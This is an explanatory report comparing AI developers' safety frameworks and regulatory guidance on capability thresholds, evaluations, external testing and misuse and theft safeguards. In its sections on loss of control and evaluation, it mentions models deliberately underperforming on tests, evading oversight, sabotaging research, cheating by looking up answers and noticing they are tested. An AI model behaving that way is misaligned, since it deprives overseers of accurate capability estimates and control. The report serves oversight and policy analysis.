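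None of the three companies attaches a number to "meaningful", "significantly" or "uplift", so the choice of baseline matters a lot. Suppose 2% of novices succeed at the stand-in laboratory tasks with old tools, 12% with last year's model and 14% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 12 points over the old tools but only two over last year's model. A developer with a ten-point limit would have to act only if it used the old tools as its baseline. If 5% of novices would have succeeded with the best models of 2023, the uplift over that baseline is nine points, just under the limit.

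Both main figures are useful. If 100 groups tried to make a weapon and succeeded at the rates in the test, 12 more would succeed with the new model than with the old tools. A government planning its defences needs that number. The marginal risk of releasing the new model is only two more successes than with last year's model, as long as last year's model stays available.

Google uses both kinds of comparison. It decides whether a model has reached a level by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are about as capable and have weaker protections. In the example, Google could find that the model had reached the level because of the 12 points, then release it partly because of the two points.

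OpenAI's and Google's baselines would give similar results today, since few people had useful chatbots in 2021. The results could differ more in future, because people without generative AI can presumably still use the latest search engines, scientific papers and laboratory equipment. Google's comparison group may therefore improve over time, while OpenAI's stays in 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold has a bigger problem, because it states no baseline and a reader can't tell which of these figures would count.

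### Automated AI research: double speed or five times

The companies' thresholds for automated research compare the pace of progress with different baselines. OpenAI uses the pace in 2024, and Google uses "historical rates". Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

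Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms use it three times as efficiently, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". A year at double speed compounds this to 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic changed the threshold again in July 2026 to settle how it applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, a chip shortage might have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research double it again, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue and the threshold is meant to identify AI improving itself at an accelerating rate. This is sensible if the worry is speed, but the company would still depend on AI for half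 its progress, and a fault in those AI systems could do as much damage as it would in a company that was speeding up.

OpenAI's Critical level requires improvements like the one from its o1 model to the successor, o3, to take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Over six months, the faster pace would produce six or seven generations of models instead of one.

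The amount of progress made before each threshold is met depends on how long the faster pace must last. The table applies Anthropic's example of a year of ninefold progress to both companies.

| Threshold | Time at the faster pace | Equivalent time at the old pace | Effective scaleup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, twice as fast | 6 months | 1 year | 9 times |
| Anthropic, twice as fast | 1 year | 2 years | 81 times |
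| OpenAI, five times as fast | 3 months | 1 year 3 months | About 16 times |
| OpenAI, five times as fast | 6 months | 2 years 6 months | 243 times |

Anthropic doesn't specify how long a doubling must last, and it can act on one it only expects, as it did in November. Its threshold can therefore, in principle, be met before any of the extra progress happens. But Google's first threshold applies only once a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development.

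An online post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's threshold comes too late. It takes "several months" to mean six and estimates roughly three years of progress in that time, but six months at five times the speed is two and a half years. If "several" means three months, OpenAI's threshold comes after less progress than a full year at the doubled speed that Anthropic watches for.

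The post's broader point still holds after this correction. Its calculation assumes, in OpenAI's favour, that progress jumps straight from normal speed to five times that speed. If progress instead ran at twice the 2024 pace for a year, then three times for a year, then four times for a year, OpenAI would get nine years of progress in three without meeting the fivefold test. OpenAI's alternative test, the superhuman research agent, might detect this acceleration sooner, but the post points out that OpenAI doesn't explain how anyone would recognise such an agent.

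The post also calls the fivefold test unmeasurable. It correctly notes that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement or explain how to tell whether two jumps are equally large. But it goes too far in suggesting that a fivefold speed-up might already be within the margin of error. It cites an estimate by Epoch, a research group, of how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power that pretraining needs, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A fivefold speed-up would shift that range to about 1 to 3 months, which doesn't overlap with the original range. A twofold speed-up would shift it to about 2 to 7 months, which does. On these figures, measurement error is a bigger problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold than for OpenAI's fivefold one, although the post notes that gains from later stages of training are even harder to measure.

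The post proposes instead that OpenAI halt when a model's "time horizon", as measured by an independent body, passes two months. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. This threshold would be much clearer than OpenAI's wording. However, evaluators would need many tasks that take skilled people about two months, and a model could be good at those tasks without speeding up research fivefold.

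The companies' different thresholds make their November announcements hard to compare. A week after Anthropic said it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated Astra at High for self-improvement and Sol below that, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI has no level between a good assistant for every researcher and a fivefold speed-up, so its research could be going twice as fast as before and its model would still be at High. The announcements therefore don't establish that Anthropic was further ahead.

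### Loss of control

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects on the odds of a global catastrophe. The same model might be below the threshold as a chatbot and above it once staff let it review the code that trains its successor. Including use makes sense because a deceptive model can do little harm without access to anything important. But it also lets a company cross the threshold without training a new model, so checking each new release isn't enough.

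Google bases its tracked level on abilities. The level covers a model that can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google's earlier approach to this risk as exploratory. That approach used critical levels to warn that a model was starting to reason deceptively. In an April 2026 update to the post, Google says tracked levels are meant to help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

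OpenAI has no threshold for loss of control and lists it as a research topic instead. In April 2025 it moved one part of the subject, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources, to that list. Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It had decided that the abilities it first described weren't dangerous enough to need its ASL-3 protections. That reason may be sound, but both companies now treat one of the more concrete warning signs of loss of control less strictly than they used to.

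### Cyber: what happened when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, gave the first public warning about Astra. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, based on a few days of internal tests and advice from experts. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High at most.

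A model can reach Critical in two ways. It can find "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had not specified those safeguards when it wrote the framework in April 2025. In August it paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. It then continued smaller-scale work under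 stricter controls and restarted a large training run on August 28.

Whether this was the promised halt is debatable. A strict reader could expect all development to stop until the new standard was ready. OpenAI could reply that the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that in early August it knew only that Astra might have reached it.

By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two zero-days. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the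 host computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it doesn't match the threshold's exact wording. OpenAI's description covers a browser and an operating system in detail, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI had to judge whether success against these targets would carry over to others, and it took the cautious view.

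Two days later OpenAI released the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI had judged that Astra's added protections, including stronger refusals and monitoring, reduced the risk enough.

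The release came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's rules require more protection for a model rated Critical, but the company can still sell it once it is satisfied with the safeguards. Within eleven weeks, OpenAI had released two more models with the same rating, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

Google would probably have found that a model like Astra had reached the only cyber level Google defines, and would then have needed a safety case before releasing it to the public. But for misuse risks, Google requires safeguards on a model's use only for external release, so its staff could have kept developing and using the model as long as the weights were adequately secure. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level, and an inconclusive result might have triggered one.

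Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the same finding would not by itself have triggered anything in it. The finding might have counted indirectly, since a misaligned model with these skills would be better at sabotage, and Anthropic can always choose to hold a model back. Anthropic may have left cyber out because it reserves its policy for the most extreme catastrophes. The omission is still odd, because cyber is the only danger for which OpenAI has had to use its highest level.

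A company that had signed the EU Code would have had to compare the model with the company's own cyber tier. The Code's safety margin is meant for results like "We cannot rule it out." If the risk was unacceptable with that margin included, the company would have had to stop developing the model as well as hold back its release.

Under the other documents, much would depend on what the company had already written. California would hold the company to its published framework. A company using the NIST framework would have to decide whether the risk was catastrophic and, if so, should stop until it could manage the risk. An ISO auditor could check that somebody had assessed the risk and accepted what remained. A safety institute could test the model and give advice. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra.

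The case also shows that a threshold's strictness depends on whether the developer must show that a model is below it or determine that the model has reached it. OpenAI took precautions as soon as it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly required the company to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under its current policy, the threshold for automated research counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. If Anthropic had treated its mid-July models as OpenAI treated Astra, METR's doubt about them would have been a reason to take precautions.

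### Training compute and perplexity as general yardsticks

Regulators also set thresholds by training compute, which doesn't depend on tests of particular dangers. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, so the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but SB 53 wouldn't cover it.

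A company that triples its training compute every year crosses the tenfold gap in about two years. Better algorithms also weaken both thresholds. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, after two years a developer needs only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations for a model that used to take 10^26. OpenAI also observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning can give models new capabilities with less training than before. Compute is still an easy first filter, but OpenAI couldn't have used it to determine whether Astra was High or Critical.

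OpenAI has since suggested a different number. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

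perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity has some advantages over compute. It measures the result of training, so the score reflects gains from more efficient algorithms. Developers can also calculate it throughout training without asking the model to do anything dangerous. But they would have to agree on the test text, keep it out of the training data, and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

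Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at using tools or finding software flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could therefore make its models more capable while keeping their perplexity steady.

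Kaplan works for a competitor, but OpenAI's own remark about reasoning supports his first objection. So does the evidence on Astra, because OpenAI classified the model by what it could break into, and no text-prediction score would have shown that it could take over a well-protected operating system.

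## How the evaluation requirements differ

OpenAI could classify Astra because its staff tested the model thoroughly before release. The guidance documents differ on when a developer must run such tests, how thorough they must be, and whether anyone outside the company must take part.

### When the tests must run

| | During training | Before staff use the model | Before release | After release |
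|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Light tests at points the company chooses | No separate deadline | Full assessment | Monitoring, and a new assessment if the case for safety weakens |
| Anthropic | No fixed schedule | None, but a published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly more risk | Published analysis, if the model is significantly more capable | Risk Report every three to six months |
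| OpenAI | Critical models need safeguards at this stage | Covers major new agents used only by staff | Capabilities Report | New tests after significant changes |
| NIST and ISO | Company decides | Company decides | NIST recommends tests | Regular or planned reviews |

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed schedule. Signatories pick trigger points for light tests, which can be quick and automated, and justify their choice to the AI Office. A trigger point might be a certain amount of training compute or the moment more people gain access. The full assessment has much stricter standards, but signatories only have to finish it before release. They repeat it if, for example, a serious incident or a new tool undermines their argument that the risk is acceptable.

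Neither the Code nor Anthropic's policy requires a full test before staff start using a model. Anthropic's 30-day period begins when the company determines that an internal model poses significantly more risk, which could be well after staff first used it.

This gap matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo stands to gain from more external testing of this kind, but the break-in is good evidence for its argument.

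### How hard testers must try

The Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. Testers may have to give the model more computing time to answer, better tools or extra training. They must try to stop the model from deliberately underperforming. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the attackers in the company's risk scenarios and the tools the model will have in normal use.

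The company writes those scenarios, so it still influences how hard the test is. If the scenario for the biology model involves a small group that can retrain a model, the testers have to retrain the biology model too, but they can do much less if the scenario involves only a lone novice typing questions.

Anthropic's requirements have become less specific over time. Its 2023 policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a threshold. In 2024 it replaced these with a general duty to match the effort expected of real adversaries, because specific methods could become outdated and the science wasn't mature enough to determine the buffer's size. The current policy commits Anthropic to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk and has no separate standard for elicitation. The 1% figure was arbitrary, but an outsider with access to the accounts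 could have checked it much more easily than "significant effort".

OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and NIST warns against narrow tests. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a consistent method, but a company could meet that requirement by using the same poor elicitation on every model.

### What counts as passing

The documents differ in what a company must do when a result is close to the limit it set.

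Sampling error alone can make a result unclear. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the safety institute in Canada's industry ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A developer that had set its danger level at 85% couldn't tell from this test whether the model was below that level. Because of the Code's safety margin, a signatory should treat this result as a possible failure. Under the NIST framework, the company decides how to handle the uncertainty.

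The Code also requires companies to test their safeguards under attack, then compare the risk with those safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. This shows the AI Office how much the case for release depends on the safeguards. But the final risk estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", which leaves officials little to check.

Anthropic used to have its board approve specific tests in advance. It stopped in 2024 because the best tests changed too often, and fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict. It now relies on an overall argument about the evidence. This is reasonable when tests go out of date within months, but after seeing the results, a company can adjust an argument much more easily than a test its board has already approved.

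### Who must do the testing

Under the Code, both the company's staff and outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. The outside evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company, and the company must not control their conclusions. They need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security.

The company has to give them what its own testers would need:

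- **Access:** the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and internal activity
- **Information:** the model's instructions, relevant training data and past test results
- **Time:** at least 20 business days for most risks and methods
- **Resources:** enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and fix faults

Twenty business days is a long time in this industry. An outside tester who started on the day of OpenAI's first warning about Astra would have had 19 business days before the release. The developer also can't store or analyse testers' inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train the model on their questions.

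The first exemption is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the Code's full assessment, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it raises no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. A company applies this exemption to each risk separately, so it might need outsiders to test a model for cyberattack risk but not for manipulation risk.

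This exemption sensibly spares companies from repeating expensive tests on a smaller version of a model they already sell. But the Code lets them disregard minor gains in capability, and these can add up. Suppose a model scores 40% on a biology benchmark and each successor scores one point more than the last. If the company treats one point as minor and uses each model as the reference for the next, the tenth successor scores 50% without any new outside test. The AI Office receives a justification each time and could object, but the wording of the exemption doesn't clearly prevent companies from doing this.

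The second exemption is for a company that can't find a qualified tester. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any testers it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose better filters reduce the biology model's uplift to six points, and the developer adds three for weak elicitation. The total of nine is under its limit of ten. If it adds two more because no outsider tested the model, the total is 11 and it can't release the model. The Code doesn't specify how much to add, so the developer could instead add half a point and stay under the limit.

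The developers' own promises on outside testing are weaker than the Code's. If no outsider tested its model, a signatory to the Code has to explain why to the AI Office, whereas the developers' frameworks leave the choice to the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside tests of capabilities if the company thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Google's framework lets the company bring in outsiders if it needs their expertise. Anthropic's policy includes tests by external parties "as appropriate".

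Anthropic has firmer rules for outside review of its Risk Reports. Now that it has met the automated research threshold, significant redactions in its next report should trigger a review. Redactions are significant if they stop readers from meaningfully judging the report's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide whether redactions meet that test. A review that the Trust requests may be private.

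These reviewers assess Anthropic's argument and don't have to test the model themselves. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board sees the report, which would make the review much more useful.

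Under the NIST framework, a company could have another of its own teams evaluate a model instead of outsiders, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require outside testing of a model.

### What must be published

Under the Code, the most detailed information goes to the AI Office. The Model Report must include any available reports from outside testers, who keep control over publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality. The company doesn't have to publish even a summary for a "similarly safe" model.

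Unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies, the Code also requires the company to give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This lets people the company didn't hire find its mistakes. The company may not retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

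Anthropic commits to more public disclosure than the Code requires. It publishes every Risk Report, marks each redaction and tries to explain it briefly. Outside reviewers can criticise both the report and Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences.

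Even so, redactions can change what readers conclude. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report cast doubt on the public estimate by adding that the company's research had plausibly accelerated by more than a factor of two. The public learned of this doubt only through an outside reader.

NIST and ISO don't require a company to publish its test results. California requires large developers to publish reports that describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer may lawfully report that none were.

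### What the safety institutes agreed on and left open

The international network's July guidance is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). It builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guide to automated benchmark tests, which was still a draft for public comment in February (NIST, 2026).

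*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) gives its most concrete advice on elicitation. It recommends that testers divide their questions into three separate sets: two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to find the prompts and settings that work best, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 200 biology questions, that could mean 4, 150 and 46.

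Using separate questions for tuning and scoring prevents the common mistake of trying, say, 30 prompts on the same questions and reporting the best score, when some of the improvement is luck. But scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. A score of 80% on 46 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with under six on all 200. The network notes that a tester with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

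Testers should also record whether safeguards were on, keep full logs and look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. If a model mentions that it may be in a test, they should report that. A model may also notice without mentioning it, and the network treats measuring such awareness as an open research problem.

The guidance covers only existing tests that software can grade. It leaves out the tests that matter most for the thresholds, including uplift studies with people, attacks on safeguards and tests of agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the developer of the biology model would still have to decide what score should stop a release.

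The members had listed five open questions in February, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- whether each test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what testers with limited money and time should do first
- which methods and results they should share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, instead of only the model

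Several members have since published their own answers. Canada's institute wants testers to be open by default but to withhold dangerous questions and ways around safeguards. It also advises keeping part of each test private so that developers can't train on it, though testers still disagree about how much. The AI Security Institute says the network will focus particularly on agents next, which is the right priority given the break-ins of summer 2026.

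### Outside assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

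OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations that will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

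| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team | Limited to the agreed scope, for six people over four months | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
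| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it | Apollo may explain its working conditions and limits | No results about models used only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |

METR has the broadest access of the three. Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's November review showed how much evidence redactions can remove.

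Apollo Research will look at training, testing and internal use, so its work could help close the gap before release. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its limits publicly as essential.

The restrictions on Transluce are tighter. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, even though outsiders know least about internal use. It has some protections in return. It takes no payment from OpenAI, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

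Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the retreat may be temporary.

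None of these arrangements alone would satisfy the Code's rule for the biology model. Transluce, for example, has more than 20 business days, but it is studying OpenAI's alignment tests, not whether a novice could make a weapon.

### One model under every set of rules

Suppose the developer of the biology model wants a single test programme to serve as many documents as possible. It recruits 250 novices and divides them into five groups of 50. Two groups get the model, one with filters and one without. The third gets the tools of 2021, which is OpenAI's baseline, and the fourth gets today's tools without generative AI, which is Google's. The fifth gets last year's best model, to provide an estimate of marginal risk. Three separate studies, each with its own two model groups and one comparison group, would need 450 people.

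| Guidance | Tests for the new model | Main documents | What the shared programme covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, with outside testers | Model Report; public summary if necessary | Weapons uplift, if outsiders also test the model |
| Anthropic's policy | Weapons, misaligned models and automated research | Analysis at release if significantly more capable; Risk Report | Help for people with basic training |
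| OpenAI's framework | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and self-improvement | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report | The High level for biology |
| Google's framework | Early-warning tests for its critical levels | Safety case if the model reaches a misuse level | Biology |
| California's SB 53 | The tests in the company's own framework | Public report; summaries of internal risks for the state | Any of those tests that match |
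| NIST framework | Tests against the company's risk tolerance | Records of the tolerance, results and unmeasured risks | The biology results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A consistent risk assessment | Risk and impact assessments; Statement of Applicability | Evidence for both assessments |
| Safety institutes | Whatever the institute and company agree | None required | Tasks the institute can repeat |

A shared evaluation programme has to meet the strictest requirement on each point, so it should use the Code's elicitation standard and give outside testers the model without filters. A safety institute might serve as the outside tester, since the Code defines independent testers as those the company neither funds nor controls. Anthropic's upper threshold would still need a separate study of well-funded teams with scientific training, and cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control would need their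 own tests.

The company also has to start early. If it spends 20 business days looking for outside testers and gives them another 20, it needs eight weeks before release, plus time to fix anything they find. If the testers got around the filters at the end of the eighth week and measured 13 points of uplift, the developer with a ten-point limit would have to postpone the launch while it improved the filters and tested again.

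## How the required safeguards differ

Better filters might get the biology model under its developer's ten-point limit, but the guidance documents mention several other protections. Some name the measures a company should use, while others let the company choose, as long as it can argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

### Protections against misuse

A company that runs a model on its own servers has four main ways to prevent dangerous use. Classifiers check for and block dangerous requests and answers. Vetted access limits the riskiest abilities to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and account enforcement restricts or bans the users responsible.

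| Guidance | Named protections | How good they must be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for itself | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, attack testing, bug bounties, threat intelligence | At least as robust as its first classifiers of this kind |
| Anthropic, for the industry | Limits on the model's behaviour, or fast detection of misuse | Good enough for a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely |
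| OpenAI | Examples of all four | Good enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google | The company's choice | Good enough for the safety case to succeed |
| EU Code | Examples, including filters, training to refuse and vetted access | Robust under attack, and good enough to make the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | The company's choice | Whatever the company's framework promises |
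| NIST and ISO | The company's choice | Good enough to meet the company's own risk criteria |

Anthropic's plan for its own models is the easiest to check because it sets a fixed baseline. The company promises filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in 2025. If testers needed 1,000 hours to get past the original filters and only 300 to get past a new version, Anthropic would have broken that promise. But attackers improve, so filters that only match the 2025 version could stop fewer of them each year.

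For models that could help design novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend these protections to more kinds of use. It would also identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on detecting them early, which could help even if somebody got past the filters.

Anthropic's advice to the industry is much less specific. The company used to list the controls that future models would need, but it found such lists "overly rigid" and now asks for a strong argument instead. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good protection. An argument is harder for outsiders to check than whether a company has a bug bounty, because they need expertise and access to the evidence.

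OpenAI's framework falls between these approaches. For each way that users could cause severe harm, the company must support at least one of three claims:

- users can't get the dangerous help, even if they try to get around the refusals
- monitors will catch them before they do too much harm
- only trustworthy people have access

OpenAI suggests evidence for each claim, such as how much effort testers needed to find a workaround for the refusals, how quickly the company fixed the workaround, and how many new accounts a banned user could open. It also plans to set a target for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't include any. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the general direction but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

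In 2025 OpenAI also stopped relying on rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, which it called a "flawed approach". The biology model's developer used this approach when it gave novices the filtered model and measured eight points of uplift. Even if fifty novices all fail to get past a filter in a week, one determined person might find a way in a month and tell everybody else. The developer should therefore also have experts attack the filters directly, as the EU Code requires.

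OpenAI reports that its cyber model Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections have to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high risk. The framework sets no target, so readers can't tell whether Astra passed easily or barely.

Strong protections also block useful work. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security flaws, as Axios reported. OpenAI's monitors can pause long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. None of the documents specifies how much legitimate work a company should be willing to block.

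A list of specific safeguards is a good minimum for dangers that developers have worked on for years, such as AI help with known biological weapons. It is less suitable for new dangers because nobody yet knows which safeguards work against them. Anthropic therefore sensibly combines a list of minimum safeguards for itself with a broader argument about risk, though someone who is free to reject that argument needs to review it.

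### Which thieves the security must stop

Filters don't protect a model once someone has stolen its weights. SL2, the lowest RAND security level in the table below, should stop opportunistic professional hackers. SL3 should also stop criminal gangs and insiders, and SL4 should also stop routine operations by leading state hackers.

| Guidance | Known biological weapons | Novel biological weapons | Automated AI research |
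|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for itself | Its ASL-3 protections, with no RAND level | At least ASL-3 | Ambitious security research, with no RAND level |
| Anthropic, for the industry | Precautions against opportunistic theft | About SL4 | About SL4 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 | No separate level | SL3 for a large speed-up, SL4 for full automation |
| OpenAI | A list of controls, with no RAND level | Not yet specified in the framework | A list of controls at High; not yet specified at Critical |
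| EU Code | A goal the company sets | A goal the company sets | A goal the company sets |

Anthropic and Google recommend broadly similar security for comparable risks. Google's SL2 for biology is two levels below the SL4 that Anthropic recommends for novel weapons, but Google's threshold concerns people with low to medium resources. That threshold is closest to Anthropic's lower one, where the recommended precautions against opportunistic theft are roughly SL2. Both companies recommend SL4 for fully automated AI research. For a large speed-up without full automation, Google recommended SL3 and Anthropic recommends SL4.

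The case for modest security at the lower biology threshold is that a novice who needs a chatbot's help to make a known weapon probably can't break into an AI company, while a state that could steal the model has its own biologists. However, a professional gang could steal the model and sell or publish it, so a novice could still get it.

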